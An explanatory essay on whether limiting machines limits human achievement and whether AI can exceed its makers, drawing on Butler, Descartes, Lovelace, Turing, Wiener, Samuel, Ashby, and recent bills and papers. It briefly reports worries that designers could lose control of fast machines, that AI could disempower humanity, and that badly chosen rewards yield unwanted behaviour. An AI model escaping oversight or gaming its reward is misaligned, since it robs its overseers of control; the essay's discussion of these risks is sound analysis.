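# Do limits on machines limit human achievement, and can AI surpass its creators?

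## The two questions and what their terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating or proving theorems. Its progress has made two older questions about machines in general practically important. The first is whether limits on what machines can do must also limit what people can achieve. The second is whether people can make something that surpasses them, and whether AI can in turn create something greater than people can.

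People confidently answer both yes and no to each question, and much of the disagreement comes from the wording. A pocket calculator is better than its designer at long division, but nobody concludes that it is the greater of the two. Banning chess engines from tournaments limits machines, but the players still win and lose as before. In these examples, the answer may depend on what "greater" or "limit" means.

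### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, took up both questions in a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The paper printed the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of a great steamship, and suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He concluded that people are creating their own successors and will one day find themselves "inferior in power, inferior in that moral quality of self-control". He therefore argued that "every machine of every sort should be destroyed".

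Oddly, Butler argued in the letter that people should destroy the machines, even though he expected machines to surpass people and people to gain by it. He thought people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In that position, he wrote, people would go on improving and would probably be better off than in their present wild state.

In a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled rewriting the letter in 1865 for a London paper and again for the novel. The novel's narrator reaches a country that destroyed most of its machines some five hundred years earlier, after a treatise against them set off a civil war. Its writer feared the speed at which machines were changing, not any existing machine. He also admitted how much people owe to machines, writing that the human race would die out in six weeks if it lost every tool and garment and all knowledge of how to make more.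 The Erewhonians therefore settled on a partial limit and destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. They agreed on that figure after arguing for several years over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle.

One writer in the novel tries to answer the treatise by arguing that machines are detached limbs. He says a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and he calls man a "machinate mammal". If he is right, limiting machines takes limbs away from people. But he also worries that machines will make people's powers more equal and reduce competition so much that the human body decays.

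It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his target was another book's "specious misuse of analogy". The step from animals to machines is itself an analogy, and the letter and the novel give little other reason to think that machines will overtake people. They are interesting for the range of positions Butler set out.

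### Limits in principle, by design and by rule

A capability limit is anything that keeps a machine from doing something. Some limits hold in principle because they follow from logic or physics. No machine can send a signal faster than light, and no computer program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Nobody chose these limits or can lift them, so it makes little sense to ask what people would gain without them, though one can ask whether they also apply to people.

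Other limits are design choices. A developer can restrict a system's scope by building it for a single task, or restrict its autonomy by letting it propose actions that only a person may carry out. A design limit applies only to the product that has it, and competitors can leave it out of theirs. Proposals for "tool AI", meaning AI that stays narrow or under close human direction, would make such limits general practice.

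Limits by rule, such as bans, pauses and restrictions on who may use a system, bind everyone the rule covers. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American versions in September 2026, and neither has become law. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard) reports that the House bill would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It would also ban any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities "across most fields", or that can take actions capable of destroying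 or disempowering humanity. Some reckless breaches would carry up to 20 years in prison.

These provisions measure different things. The 10²⁵ figure measures the computation used to build a system. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. Regulators could check this fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished system can do. The definition of superintelligence concerns ability, which is what the sponsors care about and is much harder to test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Whether that objection holds depends on how a regulator would read the definition, but it shows how a rule aimed at future machines could also ban present ones, a problem the Erewhonians faced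 with the mangle.

Some limits on AI only delay its development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, reported that he wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay and a permanent ban are both limits on AI, but they would probably have different effects on what people achieve.

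### Achievement with and without help

People also use "achievement" for two different things. An assisted achievement is a result that people obtain with the help of machines, such as a cure that researchers found using software. A cure matters because it works, and patients have little reason to mind how much of the labour was human. An unaided achievement is something a person does by their own skill and effort, such as winning a chess title without an engine. It matters that the person did it themselves, so a player who secretly copied an engine's moves would have achieved nothing in chess, even if the moves were good.

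The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement must be difficult. If running a marathon or winning a game of chess were easy, Bradford (2016) wrote in *Featured Philosop-her*, it would not be an achievement. Difficulty alone is not enough, because someone may struggle towards a goal with a confused idea of what they are doing and reach it by accident. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argued that the product, even a cure for cancer, cannot account for an achievement's whole value. She holds that doing something difficult has value in itself because exercising the will is a characteristic human capacity.

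A virtuoso who plays a nearly impossible piece without effort still seems to achieve something, which is a reason to doubt that achievement requires effort. But the distinction between the product and the doing holds even if difficulty doesn't explain it. Suppose a machine finds a cure in an afternoon and a person reads the answer off a screen. Medicine has gained as much as if the person had worked on it for thirty years, but the person has achieved very little in Bradford's sense. Limiting the machine would put the cure at risk, but it might also make the thirty years of work more worth doing.

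Many real cases fall between these poles. One example, from the treatise in *Erewhon*, is whether the human eye or the telescope discovered distant worlds. An astronomer needs both the instrument and the skill to use it, so the discovery is an assisted achievement that also involves a good deal of unaided skill.

### Greater in what respect, and than whom

The weakest sense of "greater" is better at one task. In *Erewhon*, the opponent of machines already points to calculating engines that never drop a figure. A stronger sense is better at most tasks. The American bill uses this sense in the first half of its definition, and it is the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Something can be better at one task for a long time while remaining worse overall. Birds, as the same Erewhonian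 observes, still fly better than people, who surpassed them long ago in most other respects.

"Greater" can also describe what a system produces rather than the system itself. A system might find a proof or a drug more valuable than any a person has found, yet fail at errands a child could run. It could also outperform people on every test and never produce anything they treasure.

Surpassing can also mean having greater worth, in the sense of moral standing or excellence of character. In his letter to The Press, Butler moved from power to self-control within a sentence, as if one brought the other. Test scores cannot settle questions of worth, because someone can believe without contradiction that a machine will outperform every person at everything and still matter less than any of them.

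"Maker" also needs defining, because it can mean one designer or a team. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) held that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations. He gave the example of checkers (draughts) programs that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, were clearly better than the person who had programmed them. Similar chess programs reached only a fair amateur standard. The maker in the checkers case was one designer, who may have been a poor player. A team is usually harder to exceed, since its members can pool what they know.

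Exceeding humanity is harder still to define, and it can mean two things. A machine might beat the best living person, or it might beat everything that all people could do together, given time and their other tools. The comparison has to leave out the machine itself, because if humanity's powers include those of every machine it has built, then by definition no machine can exceed humanity. When an AI learns from human writing, it is also unclear who made it, because the millions of people who wrote the text contributed something that the engineers did not.

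### What "necessarily" demands

For a given measure of human achievement, let A be the best that people reach when machines are free of some limit L, and A_L the best they reach under that limit. The claim that limits on machines *necessarily* limit people means that A_L is lower than A for every L that actually constrains machines. A single such limit for which A_L is equal to or higher than A would refute the claim.

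The tournament rule against chess engines looks like a counterexample, because it limits a machine and players' unaided skill need not fall. A counterexample is sound only if the measure of achievement stays fixed. The moves on the board are worse than an engine's, but objecting to the example on those grounds changes the measure from what the player can do to what the player and the engine can do together. Even a sound counterexample would show only that limits on machines don't necessarily limit human achievement; they may still often do so.

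For the second question, the burden of proof falls instead on those who answer no, because they make the sweeping claim that nothing can exceed its maker. Wiener's checkers programs disprove that claim if the measure is playing strength and the maker is the programmer. They prove nothing about chess, a team of designers or humanity, or about whether machines must go on to exceed people at everything.

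### How the questions connect

How much a limit on machines holds back human achievement depends on what machines could do without it. If they could only reach results that people could also reach by themselves, people would still get the same cures and proofs, but later and after more work. If machines could reach results that people could never find alone, a limit might put some of those results permanently out of reach.

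In practice there is no sharp line between the two cases. A proof might require checking a billion separate cases. At a minute each, one person would need more than eight thousand working years, while a computer that checks a million cases a second would need about seventeen minutes. A person could do any one of the checks, and the computer's work involves no understanding beyond a person's. But without the computer, one person could not finish the proof in a lifetime.

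When a machine outperforms people, they benefit only if they can use the result and want it. For example, a stronger chess engine does not help a player who wants to win unaided.

### How machines learn

Whether a machine can exceed people depends partly on how it learns. In imitation learning, developers collect examples, usually of people's work, and adjust the system's internal numbers until its output resembles the examples. Language models learn this way by predicting the next word in text. Because success is defined as matching the examples, one might suspect that the system can't become better than the people who supplied them.

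Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can work even when nobody knows the right move in advance. But people still have to decide what earns the reward, and if they choose badly, the system becomes very good at something they didn't want.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The copies get stronger as the system does, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. The system can start without any human games to copy.

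A verifier is a way to check whether an answer is good without having to find the answer yourself. Finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together can be extremely hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. The result of a game is a verifier, and so is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The checkers programs that Wiener described used wins and losses. Between games, they looked for the weighting of factors, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, that best matched the games won rather than those lost. The programmer had to supply the factors but did not have to know the best weights. No such test exists for a novel or a constitution, so people have to judge the machine's attempts, and their taste shapes what it learns.

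## Arguments that a maker cannot make something greater than itself

Wiener's checkers programs disprove the claim that nothing can outperform its maker at anything. But people who make this claim usually have reasons for it, and those reasons might still hold in cases that matter more than checkers. Some concern causes in general, and others concern computers.

### Descartes's causal principle

In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes claimed that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He thought this was obvious, because an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and a cause can't give what it doesn't have. Someone could argue along the same lines that a cause must have at least as much of any good quality, such as intelligence, as its effect. Since a maker is the cause of what it makes, it would follow that nothing a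 person makes can be more intelligent than that person.

Descartes held that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, but he did not conclude that a maker cannot make something greater than itself. He used "reality" in a technical sense from medieval philosophy, in which it comes in degrees and means something like independence. The shape of a piece of wax depends on the wax, so the shape has less reality than the wax. The wax is a finite substance and depends on God, so it has less reality than God, who is infinite. Descartes needed the principle for a proof that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite being, and argued that only an infinite being could be the source of what that idea represents.

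Chess skill is on the same level of this scale as the shape of the wax, because it depends on whoever or whatever has it, and great skill is no higher than slight skill. A computer and its programmer are both finite substances. A machine that beats its programmer at chess therefore has no more reality than the programmer, and Descartes's principle does not rule it out.

Some of Descartes's wording suggests a stronger principle. He wrote that a stone can begin to exist only if its cause contains everything in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. If "everything" includes skills, this version does apply to machines. But in objections that Descartes published with the book, critics pointed out that the sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, though none of them is alive. (Like many people then, the critics believed that flies could come from lifeless matter.) Descartes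 answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks. If they do have one, he added, then the sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause.

If the principle applies only to whole causes, it puts little limit on what a maker can make. The whole cause of a trained checkers program includes the programmer, the computer and the games the program played. The program could therefore have skill that the programmer lacks without having anything that its whole cause lacks.

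In his reply to another critic, Descartes wrote that if someone has in mind the design of a very intricate machine, the intricacy must have come from somewhere, such as a similar machine the person had seen, a knowledge of mechanics or a very subtle intellect. This is plausible for a design that the inventor has in mind, but the programmer of a learning machine may never have had its winning strategy in mind.

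### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G she warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers argued from this that no machine can ever do something people don't know how to do, because a machine does only what people order it to do, and people can order only what they already know how to do.

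Lovelace herself expected the engine to exceed people at calculating, though people would still have to supply the method. In Note F she pointed out that it could solve a problem that nobody had worked out before, as long as people knew which operations it should perform. She gave the example of about 295 coefficients that three astronomers had calculated to describe the moon's motion. Their values agreed exactly for only 101 coefficients and differed in sign for 14. The engine would remove errors of calculation, and she thought it might reach results that people could never in practice obtain with any accuracy.

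In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies to Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to think a machine could learn, but that this did not show that no machine ever could. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could have too.

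Turing also considered a version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise people. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This reply is weak by itself, because a blown fuse can also surprise people without being original. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own creative act. He replied that recognising something as surprising takes such an act whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

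Turing's explanation of why people expect no surprises is more useful. He wrote that they wrongly assume a mind which has a fact immediately has all its consequences, so that working them out would achieve nothing. A program he described elsewhere in the paper shows why this is false. It used only 1,000 units of storage on a computer at Manchester, and it answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to predict from the replies how it would answer an untried number. Even he, having written the rules, would have had to work through them to know what the machine would print.

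Turing also attacked the premise that people must know how to do whatever they order. He reckoned that sixty people programming at his speed would need fifty years to produce a machine that could pass as a person in conversation. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and then teaching it. People who teach a machine this way order it to learn, but they don't have to know everything it will eventually know, just as children often come to know more than their teachers.

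But Turing had little evidence that this would work. He had taught one such child machine a few things, but by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment gets no more information from the teacher than the number of rewards and punishments allows. Twenty yes-or-no signals, for example, can pick out one possibility from at most about a million (2²⁰). To know more than its teacher, a machine has to get the rest from another source, such as its own calculations or experience.

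Turing compared an idea given to a machine to a neutron entering a pile of uranium. The disturbance the neutron causes dies away in a small pile but keeps growing in a large enough one. He thought some human minds respond to one idea with a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. He described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't claim to have shown that a machine could.

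### What Samuel put into his machine

Wiener began his 1960 article by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But he thought designers could still lose effective control of a machine, because it works so fast that they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when it may be too late to stop it.

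Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

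This is a surprising position for Samuel to take, because his own program had beaten him. He and Wiener did not disagree about how the program worked. Much of their disagreement comes from the words "put in", which can refer to a procedure's rules or to its results. Samuel put in the rules by which the program chose its moves and learned from its games, but not the moves that beat him, because he didn't know them. His statement is close to the truth if "put in" refers to rules, but it is then compatible with a machine exceeding its programmer. The statement would rule this out if "put in" referred to results, but in that sense it is false.

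Knowing a rule can be very different from knowing its consequences. A programmer who doesn't know the millionth digit of pi can write a few lines of code that calculate it. The digit was arguably in the rule from the start, just as the theorems of Euclid's geometry are in his axioms. But a student who has memorised the axioms still doesn't know the theorems, and mathematicians get credit for proving them.

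Even the rules do not account for everything a learning machine does. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observed that such a machine picks up part of its style of play from its opponents. Samuel chose how the program would learn from a game, but he had no control over the moves other people would play against it.

In the same book, Wiener put the question in religious terms. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, the Devil contends with God, who created him. The contest is a sham if God knows everything and can do anything, but if it is real, God might lose to a creature whose powers all seem to come from him. Wiener asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game against his own creature. He saw an inventor who plays against his own machine as a limited creator, and he took Samuel's defeats as evidence that the game could be real.

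Wiener granted that Samuel had, in a sense, built the machine's intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he would have beaten it easily. This does not hold for every game, since anyone can learn to foresee each move of a perfect noughts-and-crosses program and will still never beat it. But Samuel's program was far from perfect. By his own account Samuel was no expert at checkers, and he learned to beat the program with more instruction and practice. Had he foreseen its replies, he could probably have found those wins earlier. The game was a real contest because he did not know all the consequences of his own rules. If a maker knew every consequence in advance, putting in the rules would be the same as putting in the results.

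Samuel's argument that machines have no will is stronger. A machine can play checkers better than its programmer without wanting to win, and Samuel thought that anyone who says it has a will must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. But he gave no reason to think that a machine without a will must be less skilful than its programmer. Anyone who believes that human actions are just as mechanical can accept everything he wrote about machines and apply it to people too.

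Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on what Wiener had written in 1952. He still thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified, but he also criticised Wiener's earlier view that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. According to Samuel, Wiener had mistaken difficult things for impossible ones. Storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond computers, became their main use.

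### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 the AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test. To pass, a machine must produce something by a process it can repeat, so that a hardware fault doesn't count. In addition, neither the designer nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can be able to explain how the machine produced the result from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. It fails the test because they could explain how it put its stories together.

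The argument behind the test is that a machine originates something only if its designer cannot explain how it did so, and that programs originate nothing because their designers can explain what they do. The test also requires a repeatable process, which rules out flukes such as a blown fuse. But it makes originality depend on what the designer knows. A machine could pass the test and then fail it a year later because its designer had worked out the explanation, though neither the machine nor the story had changed. If neuroscientists one day explained how a composer's brain produced a symphony, few people would conclude that the composer had originated nothing.

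It is also unclear how detailed the explanation has to be. The designers of a modern neural network can explain how training adjusted it, but they often can't say why it gave a particular answer. If a general account of the training is enough, hardly any network will pass. People might not pass either, if a general account of brains and upbringing counts as explaining what they do. If the designer has to explain why the network gave a particular answer, many networks might pass, including some that produce nonsense.

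The Lovelace Test also does not measure whether a program surpasses its designer. A program might find a proof that its designer can follow line by line but would never have found. It would fail the test even though it had exceeded its designer at finding proofs.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The mathematician and AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible. Their argument depends on the complexity of living things, unlike arguments from Gödel's theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts the argument and summarises it as follows. Building a machine that simulates a system requires a mathematical model of that system. Nobody can make a complete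 mathematical model of a complex system such as the human brain. AGI is therefore mathematically impossible, even with better engineering.

Landgrebe and Smith support this with two examples. Nobody can model even an archaeon, a primitive single-celled organism, because more than 100,000 kinds of molecules interact in it. Ordinary conversation is also complex. How long someone should pause before answering depends on whether they are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the mood, on the other person's standing, and even on whether that person has just looked at a phone. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model parts of such systems and that AI can emulate those parts.

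The argument's weak point is its premise that people must model a system before they can build a machine that does what the system does. Engineers have built aircraft that fly faster than any bird, though nobody has a complete model of a bird. Chess engines beat grandmasters without any model of a grandmaster's brain. The premise does apply to whole-brain emulation, the proposal to copy a brain in software, but that is only one possible way to build an intelligent machine. Fjelland names the philosopher David Chalmers as the best-known advocate of emulation and also cites Anders Sandberg, who sees no fundamental obstacle to it.

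Conversation doesn't seem to require a complete model either. People judge pauses without one, sometimes badly, especially in a foreign country. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people learn to converse by living among others, while a trained network has only a sample of past behaviour and will meet situations unlike any in the sample. That is a good reason to expect the network to make mistakes. But to show that AGI is impossible, they would need to show that a machine must always make more or worse mistakes than people do. They can't infer this from the machine's incomplete model, because people's models of one another are incomplete too.

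The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an earlier version of this argument in 1972, when he argued that computers could not acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. Fjelland, who thinks Dreyfus was basically right, reports that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig disagreed. They held that Dreyfus had described only the limits of rule-based systems that don't learn. If so, his argument may not apply to later designs.

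Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about AGI, they leave room for machines that exceed people in narrower ways.

### Natural selection as a counterexample

Descartes's stronger principle and the arguments that people have built on Lovelace's and Samuel's remarks all assume that a maker can't give what it lacks. The best-known counterexample is natural selection. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener treated it as a kind of learning by a whole race, and based it on three facts: offspring resemble their parents, they also differ from them in ways that their own offspring can inherit, and some of these differences help them survive, though most do not. Nothing in this process understands anything, yet according to standard biology it produced, over billions of years, people who can understand and prove theorems.

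Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, recognised this implication in 1868 and thought it discredited the theory. He complained that in Darwin's account "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". MacKenzie assumed that making a fine machine requires knowledge, so he concluded that a process that involves no knowledge could not have made living things.

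The American philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted this passage in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He thought that MacKenzie had described the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd. MacKenzie had assumed that skilful making requires knowledge, which Darwin had given people evidence to doubt. Dennett later credited Turing with a similar inversion. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations and had to understand arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do the same calculations without knowing what arithmetic is, which Dennett called "competence without comprehension".

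The counterexample works only if natural selection produced minds. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe that it could not explain the higher powers of the human mind. Descartes held that God creates the human soul, so he would have rejected the example too. Someone who agrees with them can still hold that no cause gives what it lacks, but only by rejecting the usual scientific account of the origin of minds.

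### Does the case carry over to deliberate design?

Natural selection produced minds without understanding or a plan, so a maker doesn't need either. But it had a whole planet and billions of years to work with. Human designers have far less time, so they may be unable to repeat what it did. The AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in a 2017 essay that billions of people had lived and died without any of them designing an intelligence greater than their own.

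On the other hand, designers can use selection themselves and add their own understanding to it. In Turing's plan for a child machine, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it instead of waiting for a random one. Animal breeders had long done something similar when they produced faster horses by mating their fastest ones, though they knew nothing about genes and could not have designed a horse.

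Landgrebe and Smith could accept all of this, because natural selection worked on living cells, and they deny that a computer can do everything a living brain does. The history of life is evidence about what makers need, but it is little evidence about what computers can do. But if Landgrebe and Smith are right, the obstacle to AGI is the nature of computers, and a more intelligent maker would face it too.

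Judging the results is a harder problem for deliberate design. In nature, organisms survive or die without anyone having to recognise the better ones, but in Turing's plan the experimenter has to judge the machines and may keep the wrong one. Wiener thought that a machine could learn an activity in this way only if the activity had an objective test of success, as checkers does. Without one, he wrote, the activity is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules.

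## How search and selection let a machine exceed its designer

A designer who does not know how to win a game can usually still tell who has won. In the early 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that this ability is enough to build a machine that plays better than its designer. His argument explains how Samuel's checkers program could beat Samuel, and it holds despite several theorems that seem to rule it out.

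### Ashby's chess player

In 1952 Ashby published the paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains that if the programmer writes down every good move, the computer can be no better than the programmer. Ashby instead proposed a machine that makes up moves and rules of play at random, tries them out in games, keeps those that win and discards those that lose.

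If the machine plays only against its designer and keeps changing its rules for choosing moves until it wins regularly, it will outplay the designer, who never had to know how to play that well. But it may only have found a weakness in the designer's play, and it might lose to everyone else. To become good at chess in general, it would need stronger and more varied opponents.

Ashby presented the idea the same year at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics. Two engineers there, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that noise adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well. They were right about noise, because the output of a random source has nothing to do with which moves win at chess. A machine that worked through a numbered list of all possible rules would try the same candidates and on average would need no more games. Randomness mainly protects the machine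 against a list that happens to put the good rules last.

But Ashby's conclusion does not depend on noise, because the machine learns which rules are good from the results of its games, and those depend on the rules of chess and on its opponents. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers, Ashby concluded that a machine using its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put in, because its true designer is that person together with the environment.

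### Amplifying selection

Ashby gave a more general theory in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He held that solving a problem means selecting the answer from all the possibilities, and that producing possibilities is easy. For example, a child who doodles thirteen symbols might write a correct equation of trigonometry by chance. If each symbol can be any of fifty, there are about 2⁷³ possible doodles. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. Writing the equation doesn't make the child a mathematician, because the child would doodle a false one just as readily.

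Ashby expected a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared such critics to medieval engineers who knew that a machine worked by a man can't give out more work than the man puts in. But a stoker can keep a whole factory running with the small effort of shovelling coal, because the energy that turns the wheels comes from the coal. Ashby thought a designer could likewise use a little selection to set up something that selects far more.

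He measured selection in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice by asking a secretary to ring Green. The secretary has to pick Green's number out of 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000). The extra selection comes from the directory, whose compilers matched the names to the numbers. Without it, the secretary could not find the number, however clear the request.

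Ashby had already built a simple machine that worked by selection, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not all stable at the centre, it changed its internal settings until they were. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, without working out which would succeed. A patient person could probably have found a good setting by hand, so the homeostat demonstrates selection but does not show that a machine can exceed its designer.

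Ashby also proved that if a machine of this kind comes to rest, it will have found a solution. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever come to rest. In a commentary on Ashby's other work, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* criticises him for claiming that all isolated systems move towards equilibrium, since some chaotic systems wander through almost all their possible states.

### A selection of twenty bits

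Suppose a designer lists a million policies for playing a game, where a policy is a complete set of rules for choosing moves. Only one is good, and nobody knows which, but there is a test that only the good policy passes. Selecting one policy from a million takes about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000).

The machine tests the policies one at a time. A failure eliminates only one policy, so the first failure supplies just 0.0000014 bits. If the good policy is the kth one tested, and N is the number of policies, the failures and the final success add up as follows:

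log₂(N / (N − k + 1)) + log₂(N − k + 1) = log₂ N ≈ 20 bits

The total is the same whether the machine is lucky or unlucky, but the number of tests varies and averages about 500,000. With a better test, which showed whether the good policy was in a given half of the list, the machine would need only 20 trials. Ashby gave this as the lower bound for any search by yes-or-no answers, and it equals the number of digits needed to write the answer in binary.

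The tests supply all 20 bits. The designer supplies the list and the testing procedure, such as a hundred games against a strong opponent, but could write both without any idea which policy would pass. A designer who had to choose without testing would have a one in a million chance of being right.

### The data-processing inequality and algorithmic complexity

Some theorems about information seem to conflict with this. The data-processing inequality concerns mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let W be an unknown fact, X some data about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X without consulting W again. Then

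I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

In other words, processing data can't add information about the fact that the data concern.

A similar theorem concerns algorithmic complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object such as a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any program f that takes x as its input,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. One way to print the output is to print x and then run f on it, so the output can't be much more complex than the program and its input together.

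Both theorems are correct, but they limit information, not skill. A few lines of code can play perfect noughts and crosses. For each legal move, the program works through every possible continuation to the end of the game. It assumes the opponent will always make the strongest reply, and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, few enough for a computer to check quickly. Someone who knows the rules but often loses could write this program, which would never lose.

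The program's perfect play has low complexity because a short program can generate it, so it easily satisfies the complexity bound. A million random digits are far more complex but useless for playing a game. The data-processing inequality does not limit the program either. The rules of the game already determine the best moves, so there is no uncertainty about them in the theorem's sense, and both sides of the inequality are zero. The programmer may still not know the best moves, but only because they haven't done the calculation.

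Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the apparent conflict to the classical theories' assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Anyone with that much power would know how to play perfect chess as soon as they learned the rules. For anyone with less, having a short learning program is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games.

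Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to predict what three simple rules would do to a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 steps. The models quickly mastered the first rule, which produces repeating patterns. They made no progress on the second, whose results they couldn't distinguish from random noise, but kept improving on the third, which produces a mixture of disorder and structure. Computation can therefore create something new to learn, but very similar programs differ in how much they create. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

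*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to language models that train on their own output. If a round of training uses no outside signal about the target ability, the new model can't contain more information about that ability than the old one did. In one experiment, a model set itself problems for 15 rounds and treated its most common answer to each as correct. Its accuracy on separate mathematics problems rose until round 4 and later declined. If no outside signal entered the training, the early improvement must have come from better use of information the model already had. Outside data or checks against true answers can add information, so the inequality does not imply that every self-improving system must stall.

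### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any search algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on another. Their earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible problems. The result applies to finite sets of candidates and, according to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, to algorithms that never test the same candidate twice.

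A small example shows why it holds. Three candidates, each good or bad, give eight possible problems. Suppose a search tests the first candidate and finds it good. Four of the eight problems fit this result, and the second candidate is good in two of them, so its chance of being good is still one half. When all problems count equally, no result helps in deciding what to test next.

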